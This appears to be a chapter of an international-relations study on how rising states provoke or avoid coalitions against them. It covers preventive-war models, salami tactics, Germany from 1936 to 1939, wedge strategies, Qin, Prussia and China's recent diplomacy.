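The American share of world military spending had fallen to about 37 percent by 2024. On Fiammenghi's curve, the United States may therefore have dropped back below the absolute threshold, into the range where a strong state meets the most resistance. But its share of the combined spending of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Germany, Britain and France was still about 54 percent. These figures use market exchange rates, which probably understate Chinese and Russian strength. Whether the curve now predicts a coalition against the United States depends on which total we use, and Fiammenghi does not settle that.

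China has increased its military spending every year for three decades and has built the world's largest navy by number of ships. This buildup is the clearest case of internal balancing against the United States, and it followed a long period of economic growth, much as Layne expected. It has also alarmed China's neighbours. Japan has raised its defence spending sharply, and in 2021 Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. These responses are close to the local reaction that Wohlforth predicted.

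A coalition against the United States is harder to find. Defense Priorities (2024) argues that the United States' pursuit of primacy unites its adversaries and discourages its allies from providing for their own defence. China and Russia have moved closer. They declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, and Chinese trade has helped Russia withstand Western sanctions since it invaded Ukraine later that month. But China, Russia and Iran have so far accepted few risks for one another. China and Russia have not promised to defend each other, and neither gave Iran military help when the United States joined Israel in bombing it in June 2025.

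In 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on most trading partners and questioned whether the United States would protect allies that spent too little on defence. If threatening behaviour makes states resist, American allies should have begun to pull away.

Most American allies gave ground. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, as Trump had demanded. In July the European Union accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States, and Japan made a similar deal. China, America's main rival, retaliated with high tariffs and restrictions on rare-earth exports, which American manufacturers needed, and obtained a truce. Allies that depended on American protection were less able to retaliate.

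European governments also began to prepare in case they lost that protection. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit. The European Union set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons, with rules that favour European producers. This looks something like leash-slipping, but Russia's war in Ukraine gave Europeans a strong reason to rearm anyway, and Washington had been asking them to spend more for years. The preference for European weapons is better evidence than total spending that Europeans want independence, since a government that only wanted to please Washington or deter Russia would have less reason to avoid American suppliers.

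Canada went a little further. In January 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together against pressure from great powers. The same month his government agreed to lower tariffs on some Chinese electric cars in return for easier access to the Chinese market for Canadian farm products. But this was economic hedging. Canada stayed in its military alliance with the United States.

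The sharpest test came over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark that Trump wanted the United States to acquire. In January 2026 several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers there, and Trump threatened eight countries with new tariffs. He withdrew the threat within days. Paul had argued that states gave up military balancing because they did not fear for their sovereignty, but here Denmark had reason to fear for part of its territory. The Europeans showed more unity than they had over trade but did not form an alliance against the United States. The dispute was short, and European governments still relied on American forces to deter Russia, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lasting attempt to take an ally's land.

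## Slow growth and sudden jumps

A state's share of the total power in its system can grow from a third to half over a generation or, in principle, within a year. A slow rise gives the other states more time to respond but less reason to hurry. A sudden rise may frighten them into attacking, or it may be over before they can respond. The main theory of how speed matters starts with only one rising state and one established state, and leaves coalitions for later.

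### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide what they dispute so that both end up better off than if they fought. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it grows stronger.

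A rising state can promise to limit its demands, but no court will enforce the promise, and the state will have reason to ask for more as it grows. Its rival may anticipate this and start a preventive war, attacking now for fear of having to fight on worse terms once the rising state is stronger. Levy distinguishes a preventive attacker, which wants the war, from a preemptive one, which strikes because it feels it has no choice.

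Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have relied on the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made the Germans more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

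### One jump or ten steps

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large and fast a shift in power must be to cause a war. As an invented example, suppose that two states share benefits worth 100 points a year. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and the winner would take all the benefits from then on. A war would also leave each side permanently worse off by 10 points a year. If they fight now, the established state can expect 60 points a year and the rising state 20.

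Now suppose that both know the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 60 percent next year. War would then give that state 50 points a year, so it will insist on at least 50, and the established state can keep at most 50. The rising state can offer to take nothing this year, but it cannot credibly offer more. If the established state's leaders are patient, one good year matters little to them. They expect about 50 points a year from peace and 60 from war, so they attack.

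By waiting, the established state loses 30 points' worth of winning chances. In return, it saves its own 10 points of war costs and can hold the rising state to 10 points less than its chance of winning would suggest, because the rising state wants to avoid its own costs too. So patient leaders attack when the shift in one period is larger than both sides' combined costs, as 30 is larger than 20 here. If the jump were 15 points, the established state would have 65 points a year by waiting and would not attack.

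If the same 30 points arrive in ten yearly steps of 3, no single step comes near the combined costs of 20. The rising state can take little or nothing for years while it grows, which makes peace much more attractive to the established state. The size of this effect depends on how much the established state's leaders care about the distant future. The table shows what the established state can expect per year, averaged so that later years count for less.

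| How much leaders value each year, compared with the year before | Fight now | Wait, if the rise is one jump of 30 | Wait, if the rise is ten steps of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 62.5 | 80 |
| 95% | 60 | 52.5 | 70 |
| 99% | 60 | 50.5 | 55 |

Leaders in the middle row attack a state that is about to jump in power but tolerate one that grows in steps. Leaders in the bottom row attack both, because they care almost as much about the eleventh year as about the first. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) proves more generally that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Growing in small steps therefore protects a rising state only from rivals who do not look very far ahead.

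Athens may be an example of a slow rise that still ended in war. Gilpin's *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988) traces its growth through trade, naval power and empire, while Sparta withdrew into isolation after the Persian invasion of Greece failed in 479 BC. The war began nearly fifty years later, in 431 BC. Thucydides, who lived through it, blamed it on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta.

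The result also depends on whether the costs of war are one-time or lasting. In Fearon's 1995 version, each side bears a one-time cost. Very patient leaders give that cost little weight against an endless stream of benefits, so even a small shift in power could justify a war. Powell thought it more natural to assume that war destroys a lasting share of the benefits. If it destroys a fifth of them, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before patient rivals will fight.

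### What the model assumes

The model has only two actors, both of them see the growth coming, and they can divide the benefits however they like. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

An established state has less reason to start a preventive war if it expects to have allies later. Suppose a coalition would lower the rising state's chance of winning after the jump from 60 percent to 45. Waiting is then worth about 65 points a year to the established state's leaders if they are patient, and they have no reason to attack. But if they are wrong about their allies, they will have passed up their best chance to fight.

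The model may also understate the cost of peace. Powell points out that a state has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival, and may prefer to fight if this costs more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. If deterrence took 15 points a year from the established state, the 70 points in the middle row of the table would fall to 55, and its leaders would attack even a state that grew by steps.

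A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon thinks this explains the old European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too.

The assumption that growth is visible matters most. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to arm, not from economic growth. If rivals can see that decision, the threat of preventive war is usually enough to deter it. If they cannot, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to prevent. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post about their argument on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The first two grew quickly but gradually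 and did not build powerful armed forces, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position at once.

Secrecy can therefore lead to war against a state that is not arming. In the example, suppose the established state's leaders are those in the middle row of the table. They keep 80 points for now, but suspect that their rival will either secretly make the 30-point jump within a year or never make it. Attacking is worthwhile if they think the chance of a jump is above about 70 percent, so up to three in ten attacks would be against a state that was not arming. If a quick strike would lose them only 2 points a year instead of 10, they would attack at anything above about 42 percent, and a larger share of their attacks would be against such states. Debs and Monteiro illustrate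 this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop a nuclear weapons programme that no longer existed.

### Gains too small to fight over

A rising state can also escape resistance because each of its gains is too small on its own to justify a war. This is usually called salami tactics, a term that comes from the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who described cutting away his opponents slice by slice in the 1940s. The best-known analysis is in *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the American economist Thomas Schelling, who gives the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and is eventually swimming without ever having done anything that seemed worth punishing.

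The tactic works because a threat of war is hard to believe when the offence is minor. A government may be willing to fight for a province, but its enemy can doubt that it would fight for one village, and then for the next. Schelling's remedy was to draw a clear line in advance and make the response as automatic as possible.

The tactic can work even when the victim understands it. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 model, in which a state makes a series of territorial demands and each concession makes it stronger. If small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly, the two states never fight. The rising state sets each demand so that its rival does as well by accepting as by fighting, and the rival accepts even though it knows more demands will follow. The rival ends up with no more than a war at the outset would have given it, but it enjoys much of this early. The rising state keeps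 everything the two save by not fighting.

This no longer holds when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, brings a large military advantage. The defender may then fight over the first demand because it cannot trust the other side to stop there. Fearon thinks this helps explain why Finland refused Stalin's demands in 1939, which included tiny islands he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more.

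The political scientist Dan Altman defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state simply takes, gambling that the other side will let it go rather than start a war. Slides published by the research company NSI (2018) distinguish this from coercion, because the victim concedes nothing, and from brute force, because the victim keeps its ability to fight. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat led a state to give up territory.

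The count shows that states often gain land by taking a slice, but it doesn't show that this is safe. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, Altman's later work covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated land grabs have started many of the wars since 1945. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 expecting Britain to accept it, and lost them within three months. Many of the seizures were also isolated local disputes, so the data reveal little about how often a series of slices leads to dominance.

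In 2014 Russia occupied and annexed Crimea without much fighting, and Western governments responded with limited sanctions. In 2022 it tried to defeat Ukraine outright. The United States and European countries armed Ukraine and imposed much heavier sanctions, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The 2022 invasion was much larger and also gave other governments more reason to fear what Russia wanted, so comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered more.

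### Leaders who put the problem off

Leaders may also have little reason to look ten years ahead. Edelstein argues in *Over the horizon* (2017) that they tend to put off dealing with long-term threats because they hope to profit from cooperating with a rising state now and are reluctant to act while they are unsure how its rise will turn out. He tested this on several historical cases, including Germany in the late nineteenth century and the United States around 1900.

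He explained on the website The Page 99 Test (2017) that Britain in the 1920s could try to constrain Germany while it was still weak or leave that burden until later. Britain's leaders concentrated on their immediate economic problems and cooperated with Germany more than one might expect. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, made cooperation easier by pursuing his country's grievances through patient diplomacy. Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a summary of the book, applies the same reasoning to American trade with China. An established power often thinks in the short term while the rising one follows Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its strength and bide its time.

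Edelstein's leaders belong in the top row of the earlier table, because they would wait even if their rival was about to jump. But waiting can also be the right choice for patient leaders. Even the very patient leaders in the bottom row should wait if there is an even chance that their rival's growth will stop at once, since they would then expect about 67 points a year from waiting and 60 from war. Predictions that a rising state will keep rising often turn out to be wrong, and a preventive war against a state that was about to stagnate would be a terrible waste. We remember the cases where waiting turned out badly, which makes leaders look more short-sighted than they may have been.

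### Germany from 1936 to 1939

Germany's expansion before the Second World War is the standard example of gains that nobody resisted until late. It came in four main steps.

| Date | What Germany did | What it gained | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required it to keep free of them | A western border it could fortify, but no new people | Urged France not to act |
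| March 1938 | Annexed Austria | Nearly 7 million people | Protested |
| September 1938 | Demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia | Over 3 million people and the Czech border defences | Accepted the transfer at Munich |
| March 1939 | Occupied Prague and the remaining Czech lands | About 7 million people, arms factories and the Czech army's weapons | Guaranteed Poland's independence two weeks later |

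Hitler's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936 was a pure fait accompli. He paired it with an offer of non-aggression pacts, and many people in Britain thought he was only occupying his own country. Yet it made France less able to help its eastern allies, because German fortifications would soon hinder a French attack. France could probably have driven the troops out, but that meant using force against a state that had attacked nobody, for fear of what it might do later. Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 are good reasons to doubt this, but French and British voters did not want a preventive war in 1936.

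After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that he could well believe that absorbing Austria and the Sudeten Germans was only the first step in an expansion eastward. But he did not think this was necessarily so and warned against rushing to conclusions. Powell interprets Britain's concessions in these years as a way to find out what would satisfy Hitler. If Hitler wanted only to unite German speakers, Britain would lose less by accepting that than by going to war.

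The commitment problem is worst for territory like the Sudetenland. Taking it raised Germany's share of Europe's population only slightly, but Czechoslovakia lost its border defences and could no longer protect itself. By Fearon's and Powell's reasoning, Britain and France should have been most willing to fight over such territory. They may have underestimated what they were giving up, or believed Hitler when he said the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe.

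The size of Germany's gain cannot easily explain why British policy changed in March 1939. Germany acquired about as many people in the Czech lands as it had in Austria, and Czechoslovakia had been at its mercy since Munich. But the Czechs were not Germans, and Hitler had broken the Munich agreement less than six months after signing it. In a speech on 17 March, Chamberlain asked whether this was a step towards an attempt to dominate the world by force. Powell writes that Britain became more and more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

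Britain had also started to change course before Prague. In January 1939 it received false reports that Germany was about to attack the Netherlands, and in February Chamberlain publicly promised to support France if anyone threatened its vital interests. Britain's air defences were improving, so it was better able to take a risk. These events explain part of the change, but Britain offered Poland nothing until after the occupation of Prague.

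Britain's new view of German aims would not have led it to build an alliance if Germany had been weak. In the same week that Germany occupied Prague, Hungary seized Ruthenia, another part of Czechoslovakia, and Britain did not build an alliance against Hungary. Germany by then was spending more on its armed forces than Britain and France together. Most likely, Germany's accumulated strength made its aims important, and the occupation of Prague changed what the British believed those aims were.

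The earlier concessions also made the new policy less believable. Hitler had some reason to think that a government which had backed down over Czechoslovakia would back down over Poland. If he thought so, Britain's guarantee came too late to deter him. Powell doubts that this explains the whole war, because Germany prepared to invade Britain in 1940, when it was already clear that Britain would fight.

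### Growth against the time needed to unite

Sixteen days after Germany occupied Prague, Britain promised to defend Poland. But it failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union that summer, and it could do almost nothing to help when the war began. Whether a coalition forms in time depends on how long its members need to organize and how fast the rising state is growing.

Europe's great powers tended to combine against a state when it held roughly a third of total power. At a third, a state is half as strong as all the others together, and at half, it is as strong as all of them together. Its strength relative to the others therefore has to double only once to get from a third to a half, and the others have only as long as that doubling takes.

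| Strength compared with all the others together | Share of the total | Years elapsed if it doubles every 25 years | Years elapsed if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 33.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 2 |
| Twice | 66.7% | 75 | 3 |

A state that doubles in size relative to everyone else in 25 years grows about 2.8 percent a year faster than they do, which is fast but possible for a large economy. If it starts with a third of the total, its share rises by about 0.6 percentage points in the next year, compared with almost 17 points for a state that doubles every year. If rivals need two years to agree on a response and carry it out, the state that doubles every year could go from a third of the total to two-thirds before they act. In the two-state model, a period lasts as long as the rival needs to react, so growth that would be a series of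 small steps if the rival could respond in months becomes a single jump if it needs years.

Coalitions have usually taken years to form and arm. Britain reached its settlement with Russia nine years after Germany began building its battle fleet, and Australia does not expect the first of the nuclear-powered submarines it agreed to acquire in 2021 until the early 2030s. Allies have time for such delays, and for a failed attempt or two, when their rival doubles every 25 years, but not when it doubles every year. Starting earlier hardly helps against the faster rival, because allies who begin to organise when the rising state has a fifth of the total instead of a third gain only one year, compared with 25 in the slow case.

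The calculation assumes that relative growth stays constant and that everybody agrees on how to measure power. Frightened rivals, however, may speed up their own growth. Great powers have not doubled every year through ordinary economic growth. Sudden jumps in a state's share of power have come from conquest, as when Germany overran France in six weeks in 1940, or from the collapse of a rival, as when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

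Very fast growth therefore favours a rising state if others do not foresee it or if none of them can strike alone. If they do foresee it and one of them can attack with bearable losses, a fast rise is the most dangerous kind, because that state need not wait for allies. A rise over several generations is also fairly safe if the state does little to alarm others, as with the growth of American power in the nineteenth century. But a slow rise gives others decades to notice an aggressive policy and respond to it.

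The worst speed for a rising state is probably a moderate one, at which it gains enough within a decade to worry leaders who are still in office but slowly enough that they have time to find allies. Germany between 1898 and 1914 fits this description. The evidence is thin, however. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a statistical study, points out that researchers need to know how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and records of observed power do not show this.

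A state that can control its pace might do best to grow slowly while its rivals could still easily stop it, and quickly once they are close to uniting against it. But speeding up can change how others judge its aims. Hitler waited two years after sending troops into the Rhineland, then took Austria, the Sudetenland and Prague within about a year. By then Britain had stopped giving him the benefit of the doubt.

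## How a rising state keeps others from uniting

A rising state can grow more safely if other governments keep giving it the benefit of the doubt, and more safely still if those that no longer do cannot agree on a response. It can pursue both aims by reassuring some governments and making separate deals with others. But reassurance works only if governments think they can judge a state's intentions.

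### Can others know what a state intends?

The offensive realist John Mearsheimer thinks rising states cannot convince others that they are harmless. Goddard (2018), in *When Right Makes Might*, quotes his claim that states "can never be certain about other states' intentions". Even if a government reads its rival correctly today, the rival may have a different leader in ten years. Since a mistake could be fatal, Mearsheimer expects great powers to assume the worst and try to hold back any state that might become their equal. If he is right, a rising state gains little by trying to look harmless.

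Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, thinks governments can learn a good deal about one another's aims. Democracies debate their policies so openly that outsiders can see much of what they want. Any state can also send a costly signal, an action that a state with aggressive aims would be unwilling to copy. Kydd's best-known example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that still hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have been giving up some of its best means of doing so.

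Goddard doubts that actions are so easy to read. Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, also made large cuts to his forces, but the United States reacted more strongly to his revolutionary talk than to the cuts. The comparison is imperfect because Khrushchev was relying more on nuclear missiles and needed fewer soldiers. But it shows that observers may disagree about whether a signal was costly.

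### Why a patient aggressor looks harmless

Suppose a rising state is equally likely to be benign or aggressive, and its neighbours ask it to scrap its landing ships. Either type would gain 5 units from being trusted. A benign state would lose 1 unit by scrapping the ships, since it uses them mainly for disaster relief, while an aggressive state would lose 10, since it needs them to invade. Only the benign state would agree, so the neighbours would learn which type they face. If the ships are easy to rebuild, the aggressive state might lose only 4 units. Both types would then agree, and the neighbours would learn nothing about which type they face.

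An aggressive state may also give up little by imitating a peaceful one if it can expand later. Suppose it could seize a province worth 10 units now, but doing so would unite its neighbours and end its expansion. If it behaves well for ten years, it will be strong enough to take 40 units. It should wait if it values a gain next year at more than about 87 percent of the same gain this year.

A rising state's peaceful promises reveal little about its intentions. Savic and Shirkey point out in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* that aggressive and benign states both have reason to make them. An aggressor may want an agreement so that it can defeat its opponents one at a time or gain time to grow.

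The neighbours can still learn something from a rising state's good behaviour, but how much depends on how many aggressive states would have behaved just as well. In the table, the neighbours lose 10 units if they resist, which always works, and 25 if they leave an aggressive state alone. So they should resist if the chance that the rising state is aggressive is above 40 percent.

| Aggressive states that would hold back for ten years | Chance that a state that held back is benign | Should the neighbours resist? |
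|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 53% | Yes |
| 5 in 10 | 67% | No |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | No |

A weak state's restraint is poor evidence that it is peaceful, because most aggressors would also hold back while weak. Restraint is much better evidence once the state is strong enough to take what it wants, but by then it may be too late to resist if the state does attack. In the middle row, the neighbours are right to wait, even though one in three of the states they leave alone will attack them later. An aggressor therefore doesn't have to convince its neighbours that it is harmless, only that the danger is too small to justify resisting.

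### Offers, pressure and when they backfire

A state that cannot reassure everyone can still try to divide them. Timothy Crawford, a political scientist who studied these wedge strategies in a 2011 article and in *The Power to Divide* (2021), classifies them by method and aim. The dividing state can make offers, such as territory, trade or a promise of neutrality, or it can apply pressure. The table lists Crawford's four aims with examples, some of which are not his.

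| Aim | What the divider wants the target to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment | Change sides | Louis XIV paid Sweden to leave its alliance with the Dutch before he attacked them in 1672 |
| Dealignment | Leave its alliance and become neutral | France made a separate peace with Prussia in 1795 |
| Prealignment | Stay neutral instead of joining the divider's opponents | Britain let Spain import food and fuel during the Second World War |
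| Disalignment | Stay in its alliance but cooperate less | Russia sold air-defence missiles to Turkey, a NATO member |

Crawford thinks offers usually work better than pressure, because a threatened state tends to cling to its allies. In 1905 Germany challenged France's position in Morocco, partly to show the French that Britain would not help them. Britain backed France, and early in 1906 the two armies began planning to fight together. Pressure is more likely to work when the target's allies already want to avoid defending it. Germany's threats against Czechoslovakia in 1938 worked well because neither France nor Britain wanted to fight.

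Threats can also do lasting damage. During the Crimean War, Austria sent Russia ultimatums, although Russian troops had helped it put down a revolt in Hungary only a few years earlier. *Long-Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy* (Trager 2012) compares nearly identical situations before and after those threats. In 1850 the tsar took Austria's side in a quarrel with Prussia over Germany, but in 1866 Russia let Prussia defeat Austria. Russia had a different tsar by then, so Austria's threats may not be the whole explanation.

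Offers fail when someone else can offer more. In the late 1930s Britain tried to keep Italy apart from Germany, but it could not match German support for Mussolini's ambitions in the Mediterranean. An offer can also alarm third parties if it becomes public. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing that Mexico join Germany if the United States entered the war, and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The British intercepted it and passed it to Washington, and its publication helped persuade Americans to go to war. Crawford adds that the allies of the state making the offer may object to its concessions, especially if those allies would have to give something up.

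### Qin and its divided rivals

In the fourth century BC seven large states were competing for control of China. Qin, the westernmost, had been one of the weaker ones. From about 356 BC its minister Shang Yang gave farmers land in return for taxes and military service, and promoted soldiers for the enemies they killed. Within a few decades Qin was taking territory from its neighbours.

The obvious remedy for the other six was an alliance against Qin. Chinese writers called this the vertical alliance, because it would run from north to south, and called an alliance with Qin horizontal, because it would run from east to west. Sima Qian, who wrote about a century after Qin's final victory, credited the first plan to an envoy called Su Qin and the second to his rival, Zhang Yi. Modern historians distrust many of the details, but the two policies did compete.

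Several coalitions did attack Qin. In 318 BC five states joined one, but three of them did most of the fighting, and Qin beat them. Twenty years later Qi, Han and Wei broke through the pass that protected Qin and recovered some land. Qin then worked to separate its enemies, as it had done before. According to Sima Qian, Zhang Yi persuaded the king of Chu to break with Qi in 313 BC by promising him 600 li of land (a li was roughly 400 metres). Once Chu had broken with Qi, Zhang Yi claimed to have offered only six. The furious king attacked Qin without his former ally and lost.

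The states also feared one another. In 286 BC Qi annexed the smaller state of Song, and two years later Yan, Zhao, Han, Wei and Qin united to crush Qi, then the strongest counterweight to Qin in the east. Around 270 BC a Qin minister, Fan Ju, recommended friendship with distant states and war against near ones. When Qin and Zhao fought an exhausting campaign at Changping in 260 BC, Zhao asked Qi for grain and Qi refused. Qin won and killed a very large number of prisoners. Wei and Chu saved the Zhao capital three years later, so a coalition could still beat Qin. But Qi stayed at peace while Qin conquered the other five states between 230 and 222 BC. Qi surrendered in 221 BC almost without a fight.

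The political scientist Victoria Hui explains this outcome in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). She argues that Qin broke up the coalitions against it with bribes, deception and separate deals, and met the rising cost of conquest with reforms that let it tax and conscript its people directly. European rulers such as Louis XIV more often raised forces quickly by borrowing, selling offices and hiring mercenaries, which weakened their states later.

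Hui's two causes are hard to separate. Several of Qin's rivals also reformed, though less thoroughly, and mountains protected Qin. Diplomacy alone probably would not have been enough, since Qin's enemies saw the danger and called Qin a land of tigers and wolves. Its example suggests that a rising state can keep others from uniting even when it looks threatening, as long as each of them can hope that another will be attacked next.

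### Prussia from 1864 to 1871

Prussia is a better test of whether looking benign helps. In 1848 it invaded Schleswig and Holstein, duchies ruled by the king of Denmark, to support German nationalists there. Russia, Britain and France opposed the invasion, and Prussia backed down. In 1864 it invaded again with Austria's help, and nobody came to Denmark's defence. Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and united Germany under its king.

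Goddard argues that Prussia kept other powers from uniting against it in 1864 through legitimation, which means justifying its actions by rules that others accept. Denmark had adopted a constitution that tied Schleswig more closely to the Danish crown, which broke an understanding behind a treaty of 1852. Prussia's minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, claimed to be enforcing that treaty, but he also hinted to German nationalists and to Napoleon III of France that Prussia might go further. He asked the German Confederation, the league of German states, to call its operation in Holstein an "execution" of its laws because that word, unlike "occupation", accepted the Danish king as the rightful ruler.

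In Goddard's theory, such appeals work best when the rising state can speak convincingly to different audiences, an ability she calls multivocality, and when other powers fear that the rules they value are under attack. Bismarck could reach different audiences because Prussia had both an old royal dynasty and close ties to liberal nationalists. Austria and Russia feared for the existing rules because nationalism threatened their multinational empires, so they welcomed Prussia's appeals to treaties.

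In an earlier article with the same title, Goddard (2008) names three ways Prussia's words weakened opposition. They suggested that Prussia would accept limits. They trapped governments that had used the same principles and could not easily reject them. They also reassured conservative powers about their own identity, an effect scholars call ontological security.

To see how Prussia justified its actions, Goddard examined 44 reports in the London *Times* from November 1863 to February 1864. Just over half of the justifications in them appealed to treaties or international law, and the rest to dynastic rights or German nationalism. The count shows that Prussia gave different audiences different reasons, but not that foreign governments believed any of them.

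Austria's behaviour is better evidence. It refused when the smaller German states asked it to help them take the duchies in the name of German nationality, but sent 23,000 soldiers when Prussia proposed to act in the name of the treaty. However, Austria may have joined partly because it expected Prussia to act anyway and wanted to keep an eye on it.

Other explanations are based on power or interests. Mearsheimer thinks the powers did not balance against Prussia in 1864 because the stakes were small. Goddard replies that in 1848 they had thought the duchies were worth opposing Prussia over, and that Prussia was stronger by 1864. An explanation based on interests would be that Britain and Russia saw a stronger Germany as a useful check on France. Goddard accepts that this mattered, but only if Prussia was a conservative power, and nobody could be sure that it was.

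In *Roundtable XI-14* (Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Goddard's book, the political scientist Carla Norrlof argues more simply that the great powers reacted to what each side had done. In 1848 the German side had upset the status quo, whereas in 1863 Denmark did so and refused to withdraw its new constitution when the great powers asked. In the same roundtable, Edelstein suggests that leaders who would rather not fight may choose to believe a convenient excuse.

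Britain's behaviour seems to support him. Palmerston, the prime minister, had said in July 1863 that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights would have to fight more than Denmark alone. But Britain had a small army and needed a continental partner, and it had just quarrelled with Napoleon III over his plan for a European congress. Russia was grateful to Prussia for supporting it during a Polish uprising that year. Bismarck's justifications probably made it easier for these governments to stay out, but most of them had other reasons.

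Goddard's detailed evidence covers only the first of the three wars. In the next two, bargains and old grudges explain more.

| War | Who might have helped Prussia's opponent | Why they stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1866, against Austria | France, Russia | Napoleon III expected a long war and hoped to gain from it, and Russia still resented Austria's conduct in the Crimean War |
| 1870–71, against France | Austria, Russia, Britain | France had declared war, Russia discouraged Austria from joining, and Britain cared mainly about Belgium |

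Bismarck arranged an alliance with Italy in 1866, which forced Austria to fight on two fronts, and took no Austrian land for Prussia afterwards. In July 1870 he gave the *Times* a French draft treaty from 1866 that proposed French annexation of Belgium with Prussian help, which made France look like the aggressor to the British. Prussia's speed also helped. It won the decisive battle of 1866 less than three weeks after the war began, and captured Napoleon III within seven weeks of the French declaration of war.

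The result was much harder to defend diplomatically because Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, which made France a likely ally for any enemy of Germany. Bismarck spent much of the next two decades trying to keep France isolated. Mitchell (2023) quotes his remark that a French newspaper had accused him of having a nightmare of coalitions, a fear he called entirely justified for a German minister.

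### China since 1990

Like Bismarck after 1871, China's leaders in the 1990s tried to convince other governments that their aims were limited. They settled most of China's disputed land borders, often by compromise, and joined regional organisations. In 2002 China and the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, signed a declaration promising self-restraint in the South China Sea. The next year, Chinese officials began to speak of a "peaceful rise". But China had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, in 1995, and had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

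From about 2009 China became more assertive. In 2010 the foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told a regional meeting that China was a big country and others were small, and that this was "just a fact". China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. Between 2013 and 2015 it built more than 3,000 acres of artificial land on reefs in the Spratly Islands. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but it later installed missiles there. When an international tribunal rejected most of China's maritime claims in 2016, China ignored the ruling.

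The Quad, a group of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, first met in 2007 and lapsed soon afterwards when Australia withdrew. The four revived it in 2017, and India became more enthusiastic after Chinese troops killed 20 of its soldiers in a border clash in 2020. But the Quad has no promise of mutual defence, and it depends on the other members having good relations with Washington. After the United States imposed 50 percent tariffs on India in 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited China for the first time in seven years. India was due to host a Quad summit that year, but it did not take place.

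In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Australia did not give way, and in 2021 it entered the AUKUS submarine agreement with Britain and the United States.

Japan kept its defence spending near 1 percent of national income for decades. In December 2022 it decided to reach 2 percent by 2027 and buy missiles that could strike bases abroad. It later brought the spending target forward. In November 2025 its new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China answered by discouraging travel to Japan and restricting trade. Takaichi did not retract the remark, and her party won a large majority in February 2026.

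Most Southeast Asian governments have hedged, keeping good relations with both sides to avoid depending on either. Vietnam raised its ties with Washington to their highest formal level in September 2023 and received Xi three months later. Cambodia is closer to China, which paid to expand the Cambodian naval base at Ream. In 2012, when Cambodia chaired ASEAN, it blocked any mention of the South China Sea disputes, and the foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in the organisation's history. This is disalignment in Crawford's sense, because Cambodia remained a member but made joint action harder.

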